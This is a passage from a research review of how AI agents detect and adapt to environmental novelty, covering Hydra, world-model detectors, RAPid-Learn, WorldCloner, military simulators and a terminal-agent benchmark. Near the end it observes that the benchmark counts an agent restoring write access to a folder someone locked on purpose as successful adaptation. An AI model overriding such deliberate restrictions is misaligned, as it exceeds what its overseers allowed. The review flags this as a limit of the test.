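3. It measures the distance between each observed state and the matching expected state.
4. It combines the distances into an inconsistency score and compares the score with a threshold.

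The general formula, for an episode with n states, is

C = (1/n) × sum over i of γⁱ × ‖observed state i − expected state i‖

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later differences count for less. With γ = 0.9, a difference at step 20 has only 12% of its full weight. Small errors from noise and rounding build up during a simulation, and without the discount they would dominate the score.

No model is perfect, so the designers set a threshold by hand for each domain. It was 0.009 in the three-dimensional version of CartPole, where the model was accurate. In Science Birds the model was rough, and the designers wrote a special score. Each shot added 50 points if the model was wrong about which pigs were dead, plus the difference between the bird's predicted and actual maximum height. The threshold was 10, so one pig that unexpectedly survived was enough to exceed it.

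One surprising shot is weak evidence of novelty when the model is rough, so in Science Birds, Hydra declared a novelty only if the score stayed above the threshold for more than three consecutive episodes. It applied the same rule to a second monitor, a neural network trained on ordinary games to predict how many points a shot should earn. A third monitor looked for unfamiliar objects and raised an alarm as soon as it found one.

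This approach usually misses small novelties, because the threshold must be high enough to ignore the model's own errors. In Polycraft, a felled tree yields a random number of logs, but Hydra's model always predicts the maximum. The threshold there was a difference of two objects, which allows for some trees yielding fewer logs than predicted. However, a novelty whose only effect was to remove one or two items would also go unreported.

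Comparing states can reveal a harmless change, such as one in CartPole's gravity, that a monitor tracking only the score would miss. Hydra was less general than the longer paper's title suggests. Mohan and colleagues tried several ways of combining the monitors and settled on separate decision rules for each domain. The planning machinery carried over between domains, but people had to redesign much of the alarm for each one.

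### Prediction errors in a learned model

Writing a model by hand is impractical if the agent sees only images. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use a world model that the agent learns during training. They don't credit SAIL-ON with funding the work, but they address the same problem, and the version published in 2025 includes results from three families of simulated environments.

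The main world model, DreamerV2, represents each image as a compact code. At every step it produces two probability distributions over that code, a forecast based only on the agent's history and an estimate that also uses the new image. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. In a familiar world the forecast is good and the image adds little, so the divergence is small. After a novelty, the divergence tends to jump.

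The difficulty is deciding how large a jump should trigger an alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues object to tuning a threshold, since choosing one well requires some idea of which novelties are coming. They derive the limit from the model itself by giving it a blank history. The agent treats an observation as normal if

KL(full ‖ history only) ≤ KL(full ‖ neither) − KL(full ‖ image only)

Here "full" is the model's estimate from both history and image, and the other terms are its estimates without the history, the image, or both. The right-hand side measures how much the image helps a model that has no history. In an invented example, an ordinary step might give 1 on the left and 20 − 5 = 15 on the right. A novel image that fits neither the history nor anything the model has learned might give 12 on the left and 20 − 14 = 6 on the right, which triggers the alarm.

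Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in ordinary environments and then ran 300 episodes in each altered one. Their detection method had a false-positive rate of at most 1% in every environment. RIQN, an older detector that uses an ensemble of predictors, averaged about 31% on Atari games and 28% on simulated robots, even after the researchers tuned its settings. RIQN sometimes raised an alarm much sooner. In a slightly perturbed CartPole simulation, it took 6 steps on average, compared with 52 for the new method. But its false-positive rate in that environment was as high as 68%, so some of those quick detections were probably luck.

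A learned model also has gaps wherever the agent never went. In one grid world, the agent always walked from left to right through a door, so it never saw the back of the door. When the researchers changed the task by disabling the goal, the detector often flagged the unfamiliar view of the door instead of the disabled goal, and its accuracy was 0.49. Accuracy rose to 0.91 after they trained an agent from both sides of the map. The first detector was correct that the back of the door was new to the agent, but an operator would have learned nothing from that alarm about the disabled goal.

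Detection speed also depended on the world model. In the game Freeway, detection took between 3 and 13 steps on average with a model built on a transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, and was practically immediate with DreamerV2. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) concludes that novelty detection offers significant benefits to planners that rely on world models, but leaves the effect of the model's quality to later work.

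### Rejecting inputs that fit no known class

An ordinary image classifier has to assign every input to one of its classes. One trained only on cats and dogs will label a horse as one or the other. Open-set recognition adds the option of labeling an input "unknown". The detector usually works on numerical features that a neural network has extracted from an image or video. It calculates how well these features fit each known class and labels the input "unknown" if even the best fit is too poor.

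The simplest measure of fit is the classifier's confidence, but a classifier can be confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. The Extreme Value Machine, which Rudd, Jain and colleagues published in 2018, uses distances instead. For each training example, it takes half the distance to each of the nearest examples of other classes to estimate how far the example's own class could reasonably extend.

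Only the smallest distances matter, because they mark the boundary. Extreme-value statistics describes how the smallest or largest values in a big sample behave. Under broad conditions, the minimum of many values that can't fall below some limit follows a Weibull distribution, whatever the distribution of the rest. The machine fits a Weibull curve to the smallest distances, which gives the probability that a new input at distance d still belongs with the example:

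P = exp(−(d/λ)^κ)

The fitted numbers λ and κ set the curve's width and steepness. If both are 2, an input at distance 1 has a probability of 0.78 and one at distance 4 has 0.02. With a cutoff of 0.5, the detector accepts the first input and rejects the second, unless the second is close to another training example. An example in a crowded region gets a narrow curve, and one far from other classes gets a wide curve. A single distance limit for all classes could not adjust in this way.

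The Extreme Value Machine did poorly in one DARPA-funded study of video. In *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022) built a test called KOWL-718 from three successive releases of Kinetics, a collection of clips of human activities. The classifier starts with 409 classes and is given new ones in ten batches, up to a total of 718. A preliminary comparison on the first release measured how well methods classified familiar activities, using a correlation measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The Extreme Value Machine scored 0.49 and a small neural network scored 0.72. The machine was also slow and used a lot of memory, so the researchers dropped it, though they concede that it might have been better at detecting new activities.

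The researchers kept the small network, which rejected a clip if its confidence fell below a threshold set to wrongly reject about 10% of familiar validation clips. They also tried a method that represents each class as a group of clusters. When this method received all the correct labels after each batch, it classified almost every clip as familiar. Its accuracy still looked good because familiar clips were far more common. In the sixth batch, the test set has 4,892 familiar clips and 163 new ones, so a detector that never reports anything new is right 97% of the time.

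The features a network extracts limit every method of this kind. A network trained to distinguish known activities can discard details that would identify a new one. Prijatelj and colleagues give the example of a person ironing their hair, which a classifier can mistake for brushing if its training never required it to recognize a hair iron. A detector can also make the opposite error and report a new activity because a dancer's shirt is an unfamiliar color. Rotating the videos or inverting their colors also made the underlying networks less accurate, although the activities were the same.

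SAIL-ON funded a harder visual test in Polycraft. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) recorded what an agent saw as it made a pogo stick, a task of roughly 60 actions. Some episodes included new objects, such as jukeboxes or explosives, or changes to the game itself. The new object was often small, partly hidden or at the edge of the view, as it would be for a robot walking around. Most image benchmarks instead show one large object in the center of the picture.

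Feeney and colleagues tested five detectors on single frames, leaving out novel frames in which the new object filled less than 1% of the image. When they required 80% of alarms to be correct, every detector caught less than 3% of the novel frames. When they instead required a detector to catch 95% of the novel frames, the best one raised false alarms on 78% of ordinary frames. The detector with the best overall ranking score was not the best under either requirement, so a benchmark that reports only that score could lead an engineer to choose the wrong detector.

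### Events that contradict a rule

A symbolic check compares statements instead of images or numerical distances. *RAPid-Learn* (2022), a paper on recovering from novelties, describes the usual representation, in which each action has preconditions that must be true before the agent takes it and effects that must be true afterward. In Polycraft, the agent places a tree tap next to a tree and expects to get rubber. If every precondition was met but no rubber appears, the agent's rule about tree taps is wrong or incomplete.

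A team at Tufts University built its Polycraft agent on this principle. Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues describe an early version in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, and Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues develop it in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*. Goel and colleagues define something as novel to an agent if the agent can't derive it from what it knows. A failed prediction signals that the agent's knowledge is incomplete. The agent also reasons about images, so it can detect an unfamiliar character by its appearance before the character acts.

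One research team doesn't think an agent has to detect every novelty. Suppose a self-driving car finds a bridge closed and has to take a ferry, though it knows nothing about ferries. If the detour leads straight onto the ferry, the car can complete its trip without detecting anything new, but if there is only a sign suggesting the ferry, it has to work out what the sign means. So the team's agent investigates a novelty mainly when its task is in danger or the evidence of novelty is very strong.

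Monopoly suits symbolic checks because its rules are explicit. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) gives the example of a game in which half the properties cost five to ten times as much as before. An agent that has stored the old prices can detect the change as soon as it encounters a new price. The Monopoly agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) combined planning with this kind of monitoring. An independent evaluator found that it outperformed the other SAIL-ON teams' approaches to the game, despite its relatively simple method.

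An agent that sees only the total of each roll could detect the extra dice in Kejriwal and Thomas's simulator by checking totals against the rules. Two dice can't produce more than 12, so a total of 13 proves that something has changed. With three dice, 26% of rolls reach 13 or more, and the chance of at least one such roll in ten is 95%. The check never raises a false alarm, provided that the rule is right and the agent reads the total correctly. But if someone replaced a fair die with a loaded one, every total would still be legal, and the agent would have to collect statistics over many rolls to detect the change.

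Hidden information also makes rule checks less reliable. According to *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023), agents in the open-world version of Monopoly could not observe everything the other players did. An unexplained change in an opponent's cash might result from a new rule or from a trade the agent missed.

An agent can also learn its rules instead of getting them from people. World-Cloner, as *NovelGym* (2024) describes it, learns a symbolic description of the ordinary world and then uses it to detect novelties. Either way, the agent's vocabulary limits which novelties it can capture. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't capture a novelty that its symbols and other internal representations can't express. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a paper on how terminal agents adapt to novelty, still cites both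 Hydra and the early Tufts agent.

### Balancing false alarms against delay

Under SAIL-ON's rules, a false alarm before the novelty began failed the whole trial. If a detector wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary episodes and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 40 ordinary episodes is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. An agent with this detector would fail a third of trials with 40 ordinary episodes before the novelty, even if it detected novelty perfectly afterward. To keep the failures to 5%, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.13% per episode, or one in 780, and measuring a rate that low takes thousands of ordinary episodes.

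If the 1% applied to each frame rather than each episode, a 50-frame episode would have a 40% chance of a false alarm.

Requiring repeated evidence, as Hydra did in Science Birds, greatly reduces false alarms. The table compares three alarm rules for a hypothetical detector that flags 1% of ordinary episodes, 60% of episodes after an obvious novelty, and 20% after a subtle one. The last two columns give the average number of episodes before the alarm.

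| Alarm rule | False alarm within 40 ordinary episodes | Delay, obvious novelty | Delay, subtle novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 33% | 1.7 | 5 |
| Two flags in a row | 0.4% | 4.4 | 30 |
| Four flags in a row | Under one in a million | 17 | 780 |

Requiring two flags in a row seems a good tradeoff if the novelty is obvious. Requiring "more than three", meaning at least four, would miss the subtle novelty in any trial of realistic length. The figures also understate false alarms for a detector like Hydra's, because its errors are not independent. If the model is wrong about one kind of Science Birds level and several such levels come in succession, the same mistake can produce four flags in a row.

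RIQN uses a less rigid rule, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each observation, the detector adds the new anomaly score to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, called the drift. The total can't go below zero, and the detector reports a change when the total reaches a limit. Suppose ordinary scores average 1.0, the drift is 1.5 and the limit is 3. If a novelty raises the average score to 2.5, the total grows by about 1 each time and reaches the limit after three observations. If the average rises only to 1.6, detection takes about 30. Unlike the four-in-a-row rule, CUSUM doesn't start over after one ordinary observation.

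The drawback is that someone has to choose the drift and the limit before knowing how large the change will be. In this example, a novelty that raised the average to 1.4 might never trigger an alarm. RIQN's high false-positive rates show that accumulating evidence does not make up for poor scores or settings. Both rules also assume that the change persists, so fog that comes and goes could repeatedly reset the count.

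The frequency of novelties matters just as much. In a separate test, Feeney and colleagues scored whole Polycraft episodes instead of frames. Their best detector caught 75% of the altered episodes but also raised an alarm in 22% of the unaltered ones. Even so, 95% of its alarms were correct, because about 85% of the test episodes were altered. If only 100 of 10,000 episodes were altered, the same detector would raise about 75 correct alarms and about 2,200 false ones, and an operator would soon learn to ignore it.

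### Changes that barely affect what the agent observes

The detectors were generally best at catching changes that were obvious in the data they received. The table gives some of Zollicoffer and colleagues' results. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher anomaly score to a random novel observation than to a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Delays are in steps.

| Environment and change | Delay, new method | AUC, new method | Delay, RIQN | AUC, RIQN |
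|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, invisible cars | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more | 2.9 | 0.94 |
| Seaquest, altered gravity | 45.8 | 0.95 | 157.3 | 0.39 |
| Boxing, one-arm variant | 52.6 | 0.71 | 347.5 | 0.51 |
| Four-legged robot, lower damping | 89.8 | 0.51 | 94.3 | 0.43 |
| Four-legged robot, higher damping | 112.9 | 0.51 | 103.0 | 0.49 |

Damping is the resistance that slows a robot's moving parts. Changing it affects how the robot moves but not how it looks, and the agents in these experiments received images rather than exact positions and speeds. Both methods performed at or below chance. On the simulated CartPole, however, the new method's AUC was about 0.78 for both lower and higher damping, probably because the difference in movement is easier to see in a simpler machine.

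Feeney and colleagues found that the choice of data could matter more than the algorithm. The game gave their detectors an exact list of objects and positions. An unfamiliar name in the list would have made a new object trivial to detect, so they hid new names and tested only changes that affected play, such as fences around trees or a thief. When 95% of alarms had to be correct, a detector that predicted the next entries in the list caught only 5% of the altered episodes, while one that used images caught 66%. Adding the two scores together raised this to 75% and shortened the average delay from 14.4 frames to 12.7.

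Some changes produce no evidence until the agent does something. The bouncier red bird in Science Birds looks and flies like the old one until it hits a surface. A new character in Polycraft might be essential to the task, mildly helpful or irrelevant, and Goel and colleagues point out that the agent has to interact with it to find out which. Feeney and colleagues suggest that agents move around an object to see it from other angles. A passive detector has to wait for the right observation, which may never come if the agent keeps repeating one efficient routine.

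## How agents adapted after a change

After an agent detects a change, it still has to update its knowledge. Researchers inside and outside SAIL-ON built agents that did this in several ways. Some edited a hand-written model of the world, some learned a replacement for the one step that no longer worked, and others practiced in a model they had learned themselves.

### Repairing a planning model

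The planning agent Hydra changes numbers in its model until the model's predictions match what the agent observed. Each change raises or lowers one number by a fixed step. In the three-dimensional CartPole that Mohan and colleagues used, the steps are 1.0 for gravity (default 9.81), 0.1 for the pole's length (default 0.5) and 1.0 for the cart's mass (default 1.0).

In ordinary CartPole, Piotrowski and colleagues tested a change that raised gravity to 12 and lengthened the pole to 1.1. Once Hydra's predictions are far enough off, the repair goes like this:

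1. Hydra takes the plan it used in the last episode and the states it recorded.
2. It makes copies of its model with one edit each, such as gravity at 10.81 or a pole of length 0.6. With seven adjustable numbers, there are 14 possible first edits.
3. It simulates the same pushes in every copy and measures how far each simulation is from the recorded states.
4. It ranks the copies, preferring accurate predictions and few edits, and adds another edit to the best one.
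5. It stops when a copy's inconsistency falls below the threshold, and uses that copy to plan the next episode.

With the step sizes above, a nearly exact description of the new world would take eight edits, six to the pole and two to gravity. Hydra can accept a repair with fewer edits. Piotrowski and colleagues give two sample repairs from their experiments. One only lengthens the pole, by 0.3, and the other only raises gravity, by 1.0, although both novelties they tested changed two quantities at once. A repair is a simple edit that makes the predictions fit one episode, so an engineer should treat it as a hypothesis about the cause. Later episodes can trigger further repairs. Averaged over five trials, Hydra returned to its best performance in around 20 episodes.

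Mohan and colleagues ran a harder test of ten trials, each with 30 episodes. The cart became ten times heavier after the seventh episode. They compared Hydra with the same planner without repair, and with two versions of a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learner. After the change, the planners' scores fell to about 40% of the maximum and the learners' to about 20%. Hydra returned to roughly 100% in as few as six episodes, while the network that kept training had reached only about 40% after 300 episodes. One of Hydra's repairs changed only the cart's mass, adding the correct amount, 9.0.

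When Mohan and colleagues changed only gravity, doubling it to 20, Hydra's performance hardly changed and it attempted no repairs, so a harmless change can also fall below its threshold. At 40, it attempted a single repair in 30% of trials. At 80, nothing could keep the pole up, but Hydra had no way to conclude that the task had become impossible and kept trying to repair its model.

The full search slows down as the list of numbers grows, so Mohan and colleagues added a focused version that assumes a single root cause and repeats only one kind of edit. It found the heavier cart in 1.34 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for the full search. However, it can't fully describe a double change, such as a longer pole with stronger gravity.

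Repair also worked outside CartPole, though less smoothly. In Science Birds, gravity increased at episode 7 and Hydra recovered by about episode 28, but recovery time varied a lot across the five trials. In Polycraft, the change was beneficial because trees yielded two, three or five times as many logs. Hydra corrected its model after one episode and raised its average score from about 10,000 to 15,000, since it could cut fewer trees.

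Hydra adapted to another Science Birds novelty without repairing its model. In this one, hitting the lower pig first made a platform collapse and block the shot at the upper pig. Hydra moved the task at the top of its list to the bottom, without analyzing why that task had failed. This raised its success rate from zero to about half, and the remaining misses were mostly due to poor aim.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method handles novelty, since Mohan and colleagues chose novelties they expected it to handle. People also picked which numbers Hydra could adjust and by how much. Hydra can't add a rule to its model. If trees suddenly broke only for an agent holding an axe, Hydra would have no number it could adjust to account for the change.

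### Learning only the step that failed

The Tufts University researchers behind *RAPid-Learn*, which a DARPA grant partly funded, tested that very change in a 12-by-12 grid world inspired by Minecraft. Their agent plans and acts as usual until an action doesn't have its expected effect. It then checks whether it has already learned a way around this failure. If it hasn't, it sets up a small reinforcement learning problem:

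- **Start.** In every practice episode, the agent follows its old plan up to the action that failed.
- **Goal.** It has to reach a state from which the plan can continue. Either the failed action's intended effect is now true, or the agent has achieved a later step that made it unnecessary. The planner must also be able to find a route from there to the final goal.
- **Reward.** Success earns 1,000 points, and every ordinary step costs 1. The agent loses 350 points if it gets past the obstacle but has made the final goal unreachable, for instance by wasting materials.

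Once the agent succeeds reliably, it stores what it has learned and runs it whenever that action fails. The planner still handles everything else.

A simplified calculation shows why a small problem needs so much less practice. An agent choosing at random among ten actions would get three correct in a row once in 1,000 attempts on average, and ten in a row once in 10 billion. A reinforcement learner that already knew the old task would do better than chance, but it would have to fit the new step into one policy for the entire task, and retraining can damage the parts that still worked.

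*RAPid-Learn* compares the method with two such learners, one that reuses its old policy and one that also reuses its old estimates of how good each situation is. The table gives each agent's average number of steps to adapt, with its success rate afterward in brackets, over ten trials of 100 episodes. "Guided" agents favored new actions and the failed action while exploring, and sometimes began by walking to a new object.

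| Change | RAPid-Learn, guided | RAPid-Learn, unguided | Policy and estimates reused | Policy reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | 2,350 (95%) | 1,490 (84%) | 98,000 (90%) | 557,000 (92%) |
| Crafting table on fire | 8,610 (98%) | 5,120 (98%) | 167,000 (90%) | 790,000 (94%) |
| Easier versions of both | 4,020 (97%) | 6,930 (98%) | 176,000 (93%) | 808,000 (92%) |
| Trees give planks, not logs | 6,820 (86%) | 1,720 (96%) | 68,600 (93%) | 193,000 (94%) |
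| Rubber only from a new tree | 28,500 (95%) | 37,300 (91%) | Never adapted | Never adapted |

The unguided version was faster than the guided one in three of the five cases, and it needed far fewer steps than either baseline. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from shrinking the problem, with guided exploration helping mainly when the solution is long, as with the rubber tree. The agent has to stand one block away from the tree and place a tap in between, but its planning language has no term for "one block away." Reinforcement learning found the position because it works with basic moves. The solution then caused a second failure later in the plan, because the new tree can't be broken for wood, and the agent had to learn to get past that too.

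RAPid-Learn reacts only to novelties that make an action fail, so it would never exploit the extra logs that Hydra found. The simulator also gave the agent names for the new objects and actions. It let the agent repeat the failed step thousands of times, but a robot that has spilled its materials can't always start again. A later method, *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024), also combines planning with reinforcement learning, but it handles continuous actions, such as how far to move an arm. Earlier work often assumed a short list of discrete actions.

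### Practicing in a learned model

Hydra and RAPid-Learn both begin with a hand-written planning model. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, a system developed at Georgia Tech that learns its rules by observing the effects of its own actions. Each rule consists of the situations it covers, an action and the resulting change. If a known action has a known effect in a new situation, WorldCloner widens the rule to cover that situation. If the effect differs from what the rule predicts, WorldCloner splits the rule and writes a new one for the exception.

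In one test, a yellow key opens a door until the lock changes and only a blue key works. When WorldCloner tries the yellow key and the door stays shut, it replaces its old rule. It resumes learning after two violations in a row. Correcting the rule does not correct the neural network that chooses the agent's actions, so WorldCloner simulates episodes with the new rules and trains the network on a mixture of 40% simulated and 60% real experience. In the simulations, the yellow key no longer opens the door, and the network gradually learns to send the agent elsewhere until it finds the blue key by chance.

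Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method without a world model, and with DreamerV2, which trains entirely inside a learned neural model. The figures show how many steps in the real environment each agent needed to reach 95% of final performance in an 8-by-8 grid, averaged over three runs.

| Change | WorldCloner | PPO | DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
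| A different key opens the door | 980,000 | 2,250,000 | 530,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly, closing a shortcut | 1,070,000 | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless, opening a shortcut | 83,000 | 139,000 | Never adapted |

WorldCloner beat PPO every time but was slower than DreamerV2 at finding the new key. However, it needed far less computation, with 1.6 million policy updates in the key test compared with DreamerV2's 382 million. Three runs are too few to establish small differences, and Balloch and colleagues report high variance between them.

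WorldCloner took about a million steps to switch keys. It can correct a rule after one observation, but its behavior changes much later because its neural network learns slowly. Hydra doesn't have this delay because its planner uses the repaired model in the next episode. Increasing the share of simulated practice did not solve WorldCloner's problem, and above 40% the agent did not recover fully.

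DreamerV2 failed with the harmless lava for a different reason. Its model predicted that lava was deadly, so the agent avoided it and never got the evidence that would have corrected the model. WorldCloner and PPO found the shortcut only because their behavior varied a little, and they still took more than 25,000 steps to react, since an agent has little incentive to explore while its old route works. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), which includes a chapter on WorldCloner, notes that WorldCloner's rules don't depend on the network's design, so researchers could pair them with a policy that learns faster.

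### Changing strategy against opponents

Adaptation is harder in Monopoly because the next roll of the dice will upset any plan a player repairs. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* describes the Arizona State and Tufts agent that did best on most measures in an independent SAIL-ON evaluation. The agent doesn't make complete plans. Its only fixed goal is to be the last solvent player, so it works toward useful subgoals, such as owning and developing a set of properties, and adjusts its policy as the game goes on.

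Another Tufts agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many ways the game could continue. The agent used logical reasoning to work out what had changed and passed the result to the search. Hydra works similarly, but this agent's revised model has to allow for chance and for rivals. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* explains that some of the rivals' actions are hidden, so the agent may also have to revise a rule on partial evidence.

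*Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* applies reinforcement learning to Monopoly. Its agent stores what it knows about the game in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that limits what the learner considers and is meant to reduce retraining. In one example, property prices rise five to ten times. At five times the normal price, Boardwalk would go from $400 to $2,000, more than the $1,500 each player starts with. An agent that kept buying whatever it landed on would soon go bankrupt.

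Results from games like this are harder to interpret than CartPole scores because they depend on the opponents. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* uses a rule-based opponent built for conventional play. If that opponent keeps buying at the new prices, an agent could win by buying less, but it might lose to opponents that also adapted.

### What faster recovery cost

The systems faced different tasks, so their recovery times show only rough orders of magnitude.

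| System | Recovery | What people supplied | Changes it could handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra | As few as 6 episodes in CartPole (at most 1,200 actions), about 20 in Science Birds | A full planning model, adjustable numbers, step sizes, thresholds | New values for known quantities |
| RAPid-Learn | About 1,300 to 37,000 steps | A planning model, names for new objects and actions | An action that stops working |
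| WorldCloner | 83,000 to 1,070,000 steps | Descriptions of objects, positions and inventory, but no rules | New effects of known actions |
| Monopoly agents | During play, with no comparable step count | The game's rules and useful subgoals | New rules, prices and other game details |

Agents needed less experience when people had written down more beforehand. Hydra adapted quickly because its designers had already narrowed the possible explanations for a change to a short list. That is a reasonable way to build a machine whose physics engineers understand well, but it is less convincing as a solution to open worlds, where the problem is changes that nobody listed. In their own summary, Mohan and colleagues credit Hydra with adapting to two of the eight types of change in an early version of the program's list, altered attributes and global constraints. The extra logs in Polycraft arguably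 add a third.

None of these systems handles the cases that the others do. An engineer could combine them by having the agent try a quick repair first and use reinforcement learning if no repair fits. The agent would then need a good rule for when to stop searching for a repair, which Hydra lacked when gravity reached 80.

### Hydra in military simulators

In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2024) moved Hydra to simulated air missions, with DARPA funding. Aircraft must destroy a ground target while avoiding surface-to-air missiles. Each campaign has 20 battles, and a novelty begins at a randomly chosen one.

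The move required several changes to Hydra. Several aircraft act at once and in continuous time, so the states in Hydra's plan no longer match states in the simulator. Chao and colleagues therefore compared only each battle's outcome with the outcome the plan predicted. They also gave Hydra a memory of earlier repairs so that it would not keep guessing the same location for a storm.

The table gives results from the more realistic of two simulators. The baseline agent, which doesn't adapt, destroyed the target in every battle before these changes and in none afterward.

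| Change | Hydra: target destroyed before | Hydra: target destroyed after | Aircraft surviving after, Hydra | Aircraft surviving after, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles reach further | 78% | 9% | 64% | 0% |
| Target is harder to destroy | 83% | 64% | 93% | 100% |
| Severe weather on the route | 100% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

Hydra did much better than an agent that could not adapt. Against the longer-range missiles, it saved most of the aircraft but almost never completed the mission. In a simpler, less random simulator, it destroyed the target every time after the same change, though only half the aircraft survived.

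Hydra also did worse than the baseline before anything had changed. It raised false alarms in 22% of cases in the missile test and 17% in the test with the tougher target, exactly the same shares of ordinary battles in which it failed to destroy the target. Failed missions may have triggered the alarms, or mistaken repairs may have caused later missions to fail. It is hard to tell which, because Chao and colleagues describe the baseline both as Hydra without its repair system and as the simulator's own planner. They say that Hydra's model did not yet capture all the simulator's ordinary randomness. An operator who expected few novelties might prefer the baseline.

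In another test, a protected site appeared near the target, and the right response was to call off the attack. Hydra hit the site in 5% of cases, while the baseline hit it every time. But the agent learned about the site from a news report after a battle in which it had already destroyed one, so the test measured how it responded to bad news, not whether it could anticipate it.

Some adaptations succeeded even though the diagnosis was wrong. When advanced enemy jets appeared in the simpler simulator, Hydra inferred that the ground missiles had a longer range. It steered the aircraft away from the missile site, which happened to avoid the jets too. This repair would fail if the jets moved elsewhere, and a commander who read the diagnosis would look for the wrong threat.

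The study shows that model repair can work with several aircraft, noisy outcomes and a far more complicated simulator than CartPole. It provides much less evidence about field use. Chao and colleagues chose by hand the five kinds of quantity that Hydra could repair, including missile range, a target's toughness and zones of bad weather, and these closely match the novelties in the tests. Hydra also made repairs only after a battle was over. In a simulated campaign, losing an aircraft to discover a missile's new range sets the agent back one episode, but a real air force would want the agent to adapt before the loss. Chao and colleagues list adaptation during a mission as future work.

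### Do the methods carry over to language model agents?

Large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, ease one of Hydra's main constraints because they have broad knowledge that nobody had to write down for the task. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023) uses one to supplement a conventional robot planner, which works from hand-written descriptions of the robot's skills. A monitor checks whether an unforeseen situation affects the plan. If it does, the system uses the language model's common-sense knowledge to find another way to complete the task, or reports that there is no solution.

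Many newer agents have no separate planner. The language model itself chooses each action, such as typing a command into a computer's terminal and reading the output. Such an agent has no list of numbers to repair, and its assumptions about the world are visible only in its behavior. *When Successful Strategies Fail* tests how these agents cope when one of those assumptions stops being true.

The researchers, from the University of Illinois and Microsoft, started with tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved and looked for an assumption its solution relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder. They made that assumption false without telling the agent. They kept a changed task only if the original solution failed, an adapted one worked, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in at least one fresh attempt. Seven models made five attempts at each task, with and without the change. The table gives success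 rates on 140 task pairs, the largest of three sets.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

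The average drop was 30.7 points in this set and 26.0 and 16.5 points in the other two. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always adapt better. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the changes but 12 points lower after them. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores may already be out of date. GPT-5.5's score also needs some caution, since the changes target its habits but the researchers discarded any task it could not solve.

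GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized that something was different in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause more often (78.5% of attempts, compared with 55.3% for Grok-4.20) and revised its strategy more often (77.5%, compared with 47.1%). The weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. When the researchers described the change in the instructions, much as SAIL-ON did in its "Given Detection" condition, the models recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. The rest of the loss came from difficulty acting on a change they already knew about.

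Hydra's search diagnoses a change explicitly, by testing one explanation after another against the evidence. That idea seems to carry over to language model agents better than Hydra's machinery does. An agent with a terminal, for example, can run a command to check whether a folder is writable, without a planning model. Language model agents are also far quicker than the older systems when they succeed. The better ones used only about two extra turns on a changed task, with no retraining. But they adapted within a single attempt, so the test doesn't measure whether they would remember the change the next time, as Hydra and RAPid-Learn do.

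More reasoning helped some models on changed tasks. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 41.5% at its low reasoning setting to 61.9% at its high one, while Kimi-2.6 did best at medium. Training also helped. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on ordinary terminal tasks with two methods. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised its success rate from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. ECHO, a newer method, raised the two rates to 68.7% and 26.3%. The model improved on changed tasks without training on any, although the gap between the two kinds of task widened under both methods. When half of the training tasks contained a change, GRPO raised success on new changed tasks to 27.6%, or to 29.5% when the model trained on each task both with and without its change.

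Training the model to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying raised success further, to 37.9%. The labels resemble the separate stages that SAIL-ON's designers built into their agents, although here the model chooses the stage. Extra rewards for using the labels in sensible patterns added at most one percentage point, and one version of these rewards cut success to 25.1%.

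The test's scope is much like SAIL-ON's. Each task contains one change, a solution always exists, and the agent gets credit for finishing the original job. For example, restoring write access to a read-only folder counts as adaptation even if someone locked the folder on purpose.

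## How systems estimated their own competence

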